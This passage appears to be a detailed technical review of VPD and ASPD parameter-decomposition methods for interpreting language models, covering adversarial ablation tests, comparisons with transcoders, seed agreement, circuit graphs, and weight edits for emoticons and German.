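The KL divergence under random masks was 0.238 on evaluation text, almost the same as at the end of training, so the decomposition doesn't seem to depend on the particular text it was fitted to. The divergence is nearly twice the 0.13 rise in cross-entropy under stochastic masks, even though the KL test masks only about half the matrices at each position. The masked network must therefore predict some tokens better than the original and others worse.

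### Pretraining compute recovered

For each loss, the last column of the table gives the share of total training compute that the original network had used when it had the same loss. Every training step used the same amount of text, so a stochastically masked network, at 26.9%, performs about as well as the original did after 26,900 of its 100,000 steps. With importance masks, it performs about as well as the original did after 9,400 steps.

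The unmasked network recovers only 82.4% of the training compute, despite a loss just 0.01 above the original's, because training lowers the loss quickly at first and very slowly near the end. The last 17.6% of the compute lowered the loss by only about 0.01, while going from 26.9% to 82.4% lowered it by 0.12 and going from 8.0% to 26.9% lowered it by 0.18. The percentage therefore magnifies small differences close to the original's loss and shrinks differences further away. For example, raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.08 but reduces the recovered compute by less than four percentage points.

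The percentages also depend on how the original network was trained. It was trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, far more than is efficient for such a small model, so its loss curve is very flat at the end and even a small gap in loss corresponds to a large share of compute. On the other hand, the learning rate fell gradually to a tenth of its starting value, and a checkpoint from the middle of such a run usually does worse than a network trained on a complete schedule of that length. A network trained on a complete schedule using 26.9% of the compute would probably have a loss below 2.84.

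Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published value, 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries at a single layer of GPT-4. They consider VPD's 8% to 27% favourable because VPD decomposes every layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency. The upper end of VPD's range comes from stochastic masks, which leave the unimportant subcomponents partly on. An autoencoder turns its unselected entries off completely, so the more comparable values for VPD are 8% to 12%. Because the two models are so different, this is weak evidence that VPD does better.

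### Longer searches for damaging masks

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a harder test with masks that, unlike these, were chosen to do damage. They ran new adversarial searches on 128 sequences of 512 tokens, using the same sources for every sequence, and varied the number of search steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
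| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 is already substantial, the same as if the probability of the next token fell from 100% to 44%. Still, text generated under 20-step masks was not complete nonsense. At 160 steps, the divergence is 25.3, whereas giving every token equal probability would keep it to at most 10.8. The masked network is therefore confidently predicting the wrong tokens. For comparison, setting all 24 matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

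This decomposition doesn't meet the full condition for ablation robustness. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160 or more. They would like it to be more robust and suspect that much higher robustness is achievable. Their search is fairly basic, and a better one could also improve training.

The same decomposition scores 0.83 or 40.2 depending on how many steps the search runs, so any claim of robustness has to include the number of steps. Two decompositions can be compared only under the same search. The worst case may be higher than 40.2, because the divergence was still rising at 320 steps.

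How much this matters for interpretation is less clear. Complete robustness may be undesirable, because a search can exploit harmless interference between circuits. Sharing the sources across sequences should limit this, but the search may still find masks tuned to its batch, since it can adjust at least one source for each of the 38,912 subcomponents and has only 65,536 tokens to damage. Applying the masks to fresh text would help to show whether this happens. If they did as much damage there, the decomposition would have a systematic flaw like that of the three copiers, whereas little damage would make its failure less important for ordinary use.

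### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer and its entries write only to that layer's output, while entries in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. They trained both kinds with either about 4,000 or 32,000 entries, and with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 entries active per token. They then replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in cross-entropy.

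There is no single fair way to count active parts, because the parts differ in size and reach. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three counts:

- Active parts per module, where a module is one weight matrix for VPD and one layer's transcoder for the others.
- Active parts per reconstructed MLP output, which allows for VPD using two matrices per MLP and for cross-layer entries writing to several layers.
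- Active parameters. An MLP subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, while a per-layer entry has 1,536, for one read vector and one write vector of length 768. A cross-layer entry has more, because it has several write vectors.

VPD had a smaller rise in loss than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity under both counting methods, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the result. But VPD had several advantages. It was trained to reproduce the network's final predictions, which is much closer to what the comparison measures than the transcoders' objective of reproducing each layer's output. VPD also trained on about 26 times as many tokens (13 billion compared with 500 million), though more tokens may not have helped the transcoders much. Finally, VPD selects its active parts with a large separate network that also uses later tokens, whereas a transcoder selects its entries from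 the activations at a single position.

### Matching the training objective

In a second comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first of these advantages by training per-layer transcoders on the KL divergence of the final predictions. They trained them in three ways: with clean inputs, where each transcoder receives the original network's activations; with propagated errors, where each receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders; and with only one layer replaced at a time. They then tested each one under conditions it had not been trained for.

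| Method | Rise in loss when tested as trained | Rise in loss under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Per-layer, propagated errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four layers replaced |
| VPD, importances above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

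VPD no longer outperforms transcoders when the objectives match. With clean inputs, for instance, a per-layer transcoder with 16 active entries raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did very badly when the conditions changed, while VPD's results stayed much the same. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern as per-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with propagated errors learns to compensate for the mistakes of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own MLP. They regard VPD's higher loss as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since VPD hasn't learned to compensate.

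The collapse is good evidence that these transcoders learned something other than the MLPs' own functions, but weaker evidence that VPD's parts are faithful. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, VPD trains on masks in random subsets of the matrices, so its training already includes conditions similar to all three tests. Each transcoder was trained under only one of these conditions. Transcoders trained on a mixture of all three would be a fairer comparison, and they might be stable too.

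With VPD, the loss rises by about 0.32 to 0.42 whether one layer or four are replaced. This is odd because replacing one layer should do less damage, as it does for the transcoders trained one layer at a time. These values are also hard to reconcile with the earlier results, in which masking all 24 matrices at the same cut-off raised the loss by only 0.23. Differences in the test data or procedure may explain this discrepancy.

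### Whether the parts have a recognisable theme

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a person can understand the subcomponents, but many of them do seem to have clear themes. In layer 1, for example, one value subcomponent is active on conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and one key subcomponent is active on newlines and end-of-text markers.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods more systematically using intruder detection. A language model judge is given several passages on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For VPD, a part counted as active if its causal importance was above a threshold.

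VPD's scores improved drastically when importances below 0.1 no longer counted as active. With this cut-off, its subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the cut-off by noting that dropping the weaker importances barely changes the loss (2.94 to 2.95). The cut-off may also make the comparison fairer, since the transcoders keep only their strongest activations. But the good scores apply to the decomposition without its weaker importances, which are much less informative about the kind of text a subcomponent responds to.

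Intruder detection measures only whether the passages have something in common. A part can be active on similar passages even if it doesn't function as a unit in the network, and a useful part can have a role that is hard to see in the text. For example, two query subcomponents in layer 1 respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a sequence, and the automated labelling system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, seems to have missed this. A baseline of random subcomponents, like the one in the sanity checks on sparse autoencoders, would help show how much training contributes to the scores.

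### Eight times the capacity

A method that splits features should find more parts when given more capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD for this by running it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (19,456 to 155,648). The number alive stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and L0 and reconstruction stayed roughly constant. In the transcoders, nearly all entries were alive at both sizes, so the number alive grew almost in proportion to capacity.

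The count for the original run is lower here than the 9,972 given earlier because this test used a different cut-off, which treated a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens. Elsewhere, Bushnaq and colleagues say they find mean importance much more useful than activation counts, which can include tiny, meaningless activations. Seeing the same flat result with the other cut-off would be reassuring, but such a stable count over an eightfold range is hard to explain if VPD were splitting features freely.

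They report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on the SimpleStories dataset. This supports the argument that ablation robustness discourages splitting. It does not show that 6,500 to 7,000 is the right number of parts for this network, since all four runs could share the same bias. The number of parts also depends on the penalties in the loss.

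### Agreement between random seeds

If a network has one correct set of mechanisms, a good method should find it from any random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with five seeds. They matched each part in one run to the part in another run with the most similar direction, then averaged the cosine similarities of these matches. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

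| Parts compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD components, after grouping | 0.32 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
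| VPD read vectors before training | 0.13 |
| VPD whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

VPD's read and write vectors, compared separately, agree between runs slightly better than those of transcoders trained on the final predictions, but much less well than those of transcoders trained in the usual way. Whole subcomponents agree less than their separate vectors because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors. Two similarities of about 0.53 therefore give 0.28. This average is far above the value before training, but too low to say that different runs find the same parts. Some subcomponents may recur almost exactly and others not at all.

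The training objective seems to explain part of the difference, since the per-layer transcoders fell from 0.81 to 0.44 when their objective switched to matching final predictions. When a method is trained only to match the output, its hidden activations can vary in any direction that later layers ignore. VPD still reproduces hidden activations fairly well, with a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 in a run trained on them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally train on hidden activations because a perfect match would include interference that doesn't affect the output.

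They are unsure how much weight to give these similarities. Neural networks can often do the same job in many equivalent ways, so many different decompositions may be equally faithful. The copying network in the plane was a small example, since two different splits of it were perfectly robust. But runs could also differ because each stopped at a different imperfect solution. These results don't show which explanation is right, because the main decomposition fails the longer adversarial searches. Until several runs pass a strict test and still differ, it is safer to check an important subcomponent against a second run before treating it as a mechanism of the network.

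The low agreement between seeds also weakens another test for feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one. They counted two parts as a match if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of entries had more than one match, compared with only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But VPD's write vectors have an average best-match similarity of only 0.48 between seeds, so many of them may not have even one match in another run. The 2.7% could therefore be due to disagreement between runs as much as to an absence of splitting. The result held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which supports it somewhat, but the flat count of alive subcomponents is more convincing evidence against splitting.

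### Checks by other researchers

No one outside the team appears to have replicated the robustness or transcoder results. The closest thing to an outside check is Mayner's experiment on grouping subcomponents, which used the released decomposition of the same language model. Before comparing the groupings, Mayner ran the decomposition on four samples of 500,000 tokens each. With nothing masked, its output matched the original network's, and the reconstruction error was at most about two parts in a billion.

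This confirms that the released components sum to the original weights, but that property, parameter faithfulness, was not in doubt. In later tests, Mayner did not search for the most damaging masks, repeat the comparison with transcoders, or train a new decomposition. The experiment appeared on Goodfire's own site, so it is only partly independent.

Bushnaq and colleagues have released their code, the trained network and the decomposition, which makes several of the missing checks fairly easy. For example, testing damaging masks on fresh text would need no new training. Repeating the search on the other four seeds would show whether the sharp rise between 80 and 160 steps is typical of VPD or specific to the main run.

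## Tracing circuits and editing weights with the components

Even a short prompt typically uses hundreds of subcomponents, too many for a person to study at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore select only the subcomponents behind a single prediction and join them into a graph. For several predictions, they make one selection with adversarial masks and another with importance masks alone. The two selections differ greatly in size and can lead to opposite conclusions about which parts matter.

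### Pruning to a single prediction

The causal importances from VPD training cover everything the model predicts at every position. A researcher who wants to know why "her" follows "lost" doesn't need the subcomponents that predict what follows "The". Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and search for new importances $\tilde g$ that apply only to one prompt. They start from the values that the trained importance network returns and adjust only those above zero, leaving the rest at zero. The loss is

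$$\mathcal{L}=-\beta_1\log P_{\text{masked}}(y)+\beta_2\sum_{t,c}|\tilde g_{t,c}|^{p},$$

where $y$ is the token of interest and the sum covers every position $t$ and subcomponent $c$. The first term rewards a high probability for $y$, and the second is the importance penalty from training.

The two kinds of pruning differ in the masks that produce $P_{\text{masked}}$. Importance-mask pruning uses $\tilde g$ itself as the mask, so everything outside the selection is always off. Adversarial pruning splits the first term equally between random masks and masks found by a four-step search for damaging ones. With only one prompt, the search could exploit interference peculiar to that prompt. To limit this, the search sets masks only for the subcomponents that the importance network marked as important on that prompt, and the others get random masks.

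This loss also favours overconfidence. A selection that matched an original probability of 0.547 would have a loss of 0.60, while one that raised the probability to 1 would have a loss of zero. A very high score is therefore partly due to the objective. Bushnaq and colleagues mention the alternative of comparing the full set of predictions by KL divergence, which would penalise overconfidence.

### Joining the parts into a graph

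The pruned subcomponents become the nodes of an attribution graph. Each edge estimates how much one subcomponent's activation contributes to another's:

$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here $a_c=V_c^\top x$ is the amount that subcomponent $c$ reads from its input, and $g_{c'}$ is the source's importance. The asterisk means the gradient can't flow through any other subcomponent, so the edge includes only direct effects.

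Suppose A has an activation of 4. A feeds C directly with a weight of 0.5 and feeds B with a weight of 2, and B feeds C with a weight of 0.3. B's activation is 8, and C's is $0.5\times4+0.3\times8=4.4$. An ordinary gradient would attribute all 4.4 to A and another 2.4 to B. If A's path through B is blocked, A gets 2 and B gets 2.4, which add up to C's activation.

The sum is exact because this example is linear. In a transformer, neurons and softmax functions lie between many of the subcomponents, so the edges, like APD's gradient attributions, can be too weak where a softmax is saturated. The graph also can't be used to compute the model's output, because an edge gives the strength of an influence but not the function that connects the two activations. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of how much subcomponents interact at MLP neurons, based on how often they are important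 together and how much their weights overlap. The interactions looked simpler than the worst case, but the measure is crude.

### Closing an angle bracket

On the prompt `<u, v>`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547 after `v`. To do so, it has to carry information forward from the opening bracket three tokens earlier. Adversarial pruning keeps 158 subcomponents for this prediction, and importance-mask pruning keeps 14.

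In the larger graph, the information takes roughly this route:

1. In layer 1 (counting from 0), the position of `v` attends to `<`. The query subcomponent is one that the model uses on nearly every token. One key subcomponent is equally general, while another responds mainly to punctuation and brackets.
2. Eight value subcomponents extract information from `<`. Some respond mostly to angle brackets and others to many kinds of delimiter. Five output subcomponents then write to the position of `v`, including one that is active mainly while a left angle bracket remains open.
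3. In layer 2, this information helps to trigger two more query subcomponents, and the matching keys respond to opening delimiters. The model attends to `<` again, this time partly because of what layer 1 found, so the two layers work at least partly in series.
4. MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 raise the probability of `>`.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked this route by removing subcomponents from the original model with everything else left on.

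| Subcomponents removed | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Top contributor in the layer 3 MLP | 0.158 |
| Top contributor in the layer 2 MLP | 0.243 |
| Both top MLP contributors | 0.046 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs | 0.020 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP subcomponents, the model favours other delimiters, such as `)`. These subcomponents therefore seem to select the type of bracket, while other parts of the model make a closing delimiter likely in general. The layer 2 attention outputs also help to select the type, since removing them raises the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. In layer 3, the researchers kept one output subcomponent because removing it ruins the prediction. It affects many later parts and probably sets the usual size of activations.

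The model also predicts `>` directly after `u`, but with a probability of only 0.119. Adversarial pruning keeps a similar graph of 162 subcomponents for that prediction. The model doesn't predict a closing bracket after the comma, where the expression is clearly incomplete.

### One removal, two answers

Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the layer 1 attention outputs from the pruned graph of 158 subcomponents, where the effect depended on the masks. The probability of `>` fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 under importance masks.

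Layer 1 attention matters for closing the bracket, since removing it from the original model lowers the probability of `>` to 0.015. It seems irrelevant under importance masks alone because, as in the earlier pronoun example, they also turn off the parts that would favour other tokens, so the remaining routes are enough to produce `>`.

Without this check on the original model, the adversarial result would be weak evidence. An adversary lowers any prediction it can, so the fall to 0.021 might have reflected the strength of the search more than the importance of layer 1.

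The 14-subcomponent graph has the same limitation. It predicts `>` correctly under importance masks but fails completely under adversarial ones. In the route that Bushnaq and colleagues trace through it, layer 2 attention carries the bracket's identity, and the earlier step in layer 1 is missing. The graph does contain the two MLP subcomponents that contribute most in the larger graph, so it is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but it would be a mistake to treat the other 144 subcomponents as unnecessary.

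Circuits found with only one ablation scheme are open to the same mistake. When Gao and colleagues pruned their weight-sparse models, they replaced each removed activation with its average value. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated this work and tried setting removed activations to zero instead, which usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. The size of a circuit therefore depends on how the researcher removes the other parts, even for the same model and task. Researchers could test published circuits with fairly little compute by restoring some of the removed parts, in combinations chosen to hurt the circuit's performance, and by removing the supposedly essential parts from the full model.

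A robust graph can also include too many subcomponents. Some of the 158 may be there only because, without them, an adversary could exploit a combination of ablations that never occurs in practice. The size of the graph also depends on the importance penalty and the length of the search, so 158 is not a count of the parts the model uses to close a bracket.

### Choosing a pronoun

The pronoun example from the section on ablation robustness follows the same pattern. On "The princess lost her crown", adversarial pruning keeps 150 subcomponents, while importance-mask pruning keeps six. The larger graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 under importance masks and 0.443 under adversarial masks, compared with 0.586 in the original model. The larger graph is far more robust than the small one, but Bushnaq and colleagues accept that it still misses some of the computation.

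Both graphs contain the same two main routes. One carries gender information from "princess" to "lost" through layer 3 attention, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of object pronouns. Removing the gender route's final attention subcomponent from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".

For "The prince lost his crown", adversarial pruning keeps 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess graph, 95 reappear at the same positions, but those that carry the female attribute do not. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the small prince graph, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless the text overrides it. This test is weak support because the six subcomponents aren't robust, but the removal from the full model also suggests a male default.

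The small princess graph also transfers less well to other prompts than it first seems to. On "The lady lost her crown", it gives "her" a probability of 0.895 under importance masks but only 0.275 under random masks.

### Attention to the previous token

The general-purpose query subcomponent in the bracket graph, q:316, belongs to a mechanism that spans several attention heads. Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 places around 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens.

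Decomposing the query and key matrices splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. For a query subcomponent $q$ and a key subcomponent $k$, the contribution in head $h$ is

$$(V_q^\top x_t)\;\big(U_q^{h\top}R_\tau U_k^{h}\big)\;(V_k^\top x_{t'}).$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two positions' vectors point along the read directions. The middle factor measures how well the write vectors match in that head. $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, so a pair can match well at one distance and badly at another. Layer 1 has 15 alive query subcomponents and 48 alive key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs.

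The pair q:316 and k:329 matches most strongly at short distances in several heads. Both subcomponents are important on nearly every token, as a general rule such as "attend to recent tokens" would require. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their role by ablating query subcomponents and measuring the average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

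This comparison favours q:316 somewhat, because it has the largest weights of any query subcomponent in the layer. Most of the others are also active on far fewer tokens, so removing one would hardly change an average over all tokens. Removing q:316 also removes its other interactions, such as the one with k:119, a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and brackets. A second, more specific test subtracted only the contribution of q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores on individual prompts. This eliminated attention to the recent past in all the heads that had shown it.

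The two tests are good evidence that one pair of rank-one parts produces a behaviour that a head-by-head analysis would split among several heads. They don't establish that the pair is a single mechanism, because VPD would have trouble separating many always-active circuits in one layer, as one of its researchers acknowledged in a discussion of the paper.

### Rewriting an emoticon

If a subcomponent has one clear role, a researcher should be able to change the model's behaviour by editing that subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that "o" would follow characters such as ":" or "=". The edit has to depend on context, because these characters also appear in ordinary text and code.

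They found six subcomponents in the down matrix of the layer 2 MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and very little to the same character elsewhere. They chose one, kept its read vector $V$, and replaced its write vector $U$:

$$U\;\to\;-\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}.$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the probability of "o" at the model's output, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign because the subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. For example, with an activation of −2 and $\alpha=3$, the edited part adds 6 units along $u_o$.

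The researchers measured side effects locally and globally, using KL divergence from the original model. The local measure covers the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's first character. The global measure covers all tokens in the dataset where the subcomponent is unimportant.

They compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to the original weights. They trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix to predict "o" after the chosen characters without changing the surrounding predictions.

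| Training examples for LoRA | Fewer local side effects | Fewer global side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

The edit worked, but LoRA did better when it had enough examples. Finding the subcomponent had already taken a training run on 13 billion tokens, so the claim in Goodfire's *Paper Summary* that the edit required no training is true only of the last step. The LoRA adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples.

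Bushnaq and colleagues call the emoticon example cherry-picked, because they chose it after noticing that the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such edits would work. They also used the first interpretable editing technique they tried. They suspect that some side effects occur because the new write vector disturbs the layer above.

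Ablation robustness gives limited protection for an edit like this because it covers only the subcomponent's old contribution. On tokens where the subcomponent is unimportant, it may still read a small non-zero value. Before the edit, this did no harm because the old write direction didn't affect later layers. The new direction directly affects the prediction of "o", so the same small value can now have an effect.

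### Fine-tuning by rescaling subcomponents

For a company hackathon in 2026, one of the VPD researchers tried a more restricted kind of edit, in which training could only rescale existing subcomponents. The researcher aimed to destroy the same 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English. The study was exploratory and covered only this task, and AI agents ran the experiments.

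The researcher first trained the scale factors of 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. With little German training text, this damaged English less than training a rank-one LoRA on every matrix, but with more text, LoRA did less damage. The training objective mistakenly protected only English, and both methods often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well.

This may be because most of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general, according to their automatically generated labels. Only one label mentioned German alone. The researcher then trained just that subcomponent's scale factor, a single number. The best solutions made it negative, which reversed the subcomponent's effect. About four German tokens were enough to reduce German predictions to chance while raising the English loss by less than 0.1, whereas the LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens.

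The single-number edit also barely affected French and Spanish, although the objective didn't protect them. A LoRA restricted to the same weight matrix still damaged both, so the choice of matrix doesn't explain the difference. The edit did damage Italian, and closer inspection indicated that the subcomponent wasn't purely German, so its label was incomplete.

The researcher admits that comparing four tokens with 32 overstates the saving, because the decomposition and its labels had already used plenty of German text. The researcher also picked the single subcomponent after seeing the first edit's side effects. A reader asked whether sparse autoencoders would have done as well. The researcher had not tested this, partly because the autoencoders' directions describe activations and there is no obvious equivalent edit to the weights.

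## Learning components of larger models from local signals

All of these edits changed the same 67-million-parameter model. VPD evaluates a subcomponent by how masking it changes the model's final predictions, so the training signal for an early matrix has to pass back through every later layer. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that this makes the method hard to use on deeper models. They propose Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which evaluates subcomponents at the output of their own matrix, and apply it to single matrices from models with up to eight billion parameters.

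### One code for activations and weights

ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of rank-one subcomponents together. The encoder turns an activation vector $r$ from near the matrix into a long list $s$ that is almost all zeros. Each entry $s_c$ has two uses. The decoder uses it to rebuild $r$, and wherever it is positive, it also switches on subcomponent $c$:

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(V_c^\top x)\,U_c,\qquad g_c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_c>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

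Here $x$ is the matrix's input and $\hat y$ estimates its output, $Wx$. For most matrices, $r$ comes from the residual stream just before the block. For the attention output matrix, it comes from just after the block, because that matrix handles information from other positions.

Ideally, Cao and colleagues would tie each subcomponent to a few activation features by measuring how removing one affects the other. With 24,576 of each, this would require measuring about 604 million pairs at every training step. Sharing one list between subcomponents and features avoids these measurements by giving each subcomponent exactly one feature.

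The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASPD}}=\underbrace{\|Wx-\hat y\|^2}_{\text{internal}}+\lambda_{\text{act}}\underbrace{\|r-d(s)\|^2}_{\text{activation}}+\lambda_{\text{sparse}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}(s).$$

The internal loss measures how well the active subcomponents reproduce the matrix's output, and the activation loss measures how well the decoder $d$ rebuilds $r$ from the same list. The third term penalises long lists. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace this term with a rule that keeps only the largest entries in each batch, 32 per token on average. They therefore choose the number of active subcomponents in advance, as in APD.

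None of these terms requires the subcomponents to sum to the weights or to be robust to ablation. For example, the single-entry matrix $W=1$, which copies its input, could be given two subcomponents, one with $U=V=1$ that is on for positive inputs and one with $U=V=-1$ that is on for negative inputs. The output is always right, so the internal loss is zero. But each subcomponent equals 1, so they sum to 2, and turning both on doubles the output. Subtracting the first from $W$ leaves 0, so the output is also zero for negative inputs, where that subcomponent was supposed to be off.

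### Transcoders as a special case

To turn ASPD into a transcoder, set $\lambda_{\text{act}}$ to zero, let the encoder read the matrix's own input, and use each read vector $V_c$ as the encoder direction for entry $c$. A subcomponent is then on exactly when $V_c^\top x$ is positive, so

$$\hat y=\sum_c \text{ReLU}(V_c^\top x)\,U_c,$$

which is a transcoder without its bias terms. Cao and colleagues call this version PD Transcoder. The two subcomponents in the $W=1$ example form one, since $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)=x$. Full ASPD separates the direction that switches a subcomponent on from the direction it reads.

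Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. Braun and colleagues had treated the two as related but different in the APD paper. A transcoder entry is active when its input passes a threshold, whereas a parameter component is active when it affects the output. They also pointed out that a transcoder with a finite number of entries can never match a nonlinear layer perfectly. This limit doesn't apply to a single matrix, which is linear, but the difference in what counts as active remains. PD Transcoder decomposes the weights only in the sense that its active parts reproduce what the matrix does on the training data.

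### Results on GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: an MLP up matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an MLP down matrix in layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in layer 17 of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. Each run used 2 billion tokens and a target L0 of 32, with 24,576 subcomponents for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the other two models. They compared ASPD and PD Transcoder with VPD and a version of VPD that adds the internal loss.

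They used three main tests:

- Intruder detection, the odd-one-out test from the VPD paper. Chance is again 0.20.
- Semantic matching. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and paired each subcomponent with the feature it seemed to affect most. A language model judge rated how similar their example passages were, from 1 to 3. The score is the margin over random pairs, so 0 is chance.
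- Edit localisation. They deleted the subcomponents with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured the share of the total change in features that fell on it. The score divides this share by the share for a random deletion of the same size.

| Test | Model | ASPD | PD Transcoder | VPD | VPD with internal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
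| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Matching | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Edit, one feature | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

ASPD beats VPD on every row, usually by far more than the margin of error. VPD's subcomponents are also more redundant. On Gemma, the set of tokens that activates one subcomponent has an average overlap with the set that activates another of 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD. PD Transcoder does about as well as ASPD on many rows, which means that much of ASPD's lead over VPD doesn't depend on ASPD's activation loss.

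The edit scores overstate how good the edits were. In the Qwen test, only 5.3% of the total change fell on the target feature with ASPD, compared with 5.0% for PD Transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. ASPD's ratio of 6.7 is much higher than PD Transcoder's mainly because random ASPD deletions were less localised. The score also covers only tokens on which a target feature is active, so an edit like the one to $W=1$, which causes its damage where the subcomponent was off, could still score well.

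### How much the internal loss explains

Cao and colleagues' runs suggest that something other than the local signal matters more to ASPD's success, although they credit the signal with part of it. Adding the internal loss to VPD raised VPD's intruder score by only 0.02 to 0.06, and greatly reduced redundancy on Gemma but increased it on Qwen. These changes may not come from the loss alone, because those runs also had a controller that steered L0 towards the target and the plain VPD runs did not.

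Cao and colleagues also ran VPD with the internal loss but without the ablation losses, so training used no signal from the final output. The intruder scores were 0.28 on GPT-2, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.27 on Qwen, still far below ASPD's. This run kept VPD's importance network and sparsity penalty, while ASPD and PD Transcoder use a simple encoder that processes one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of entries. The gap therefore seems to come more from how each method chooses its active parts than from where it measures the error.

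The choice may also help ASPD on the tests. The autoencoder that supplies the features for matching and editing has the same kind of encoder as ASPD. A judge can also more easily spot a theme when a part responds to the current token, whereas VPD's importances can depend on the whole passage.

### How closely the VPD runs follow its authors' advice

Cao and colleagues describe their VPD runs as faithful to the original implementation. They copied several of its settings, but Bushnaq and colleagues recommend retuning some of those settings for each new model.

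| Setting | Advice or practice of Bushnaq and colleagues | VPD runs by Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | Up to about twice the number in use; 3,072 for an up matrix the same size as GPT-2's | 24,576 for GPT-2's up matrix |
| Depth of importance network | Half to twice the model's depth | 4 layers for GPT-2, which has 12; 5 for Gemma and Qwen |
| Importance coefficient | Tune for each model; 0.0002 in their own run | 0.00001 for all three |
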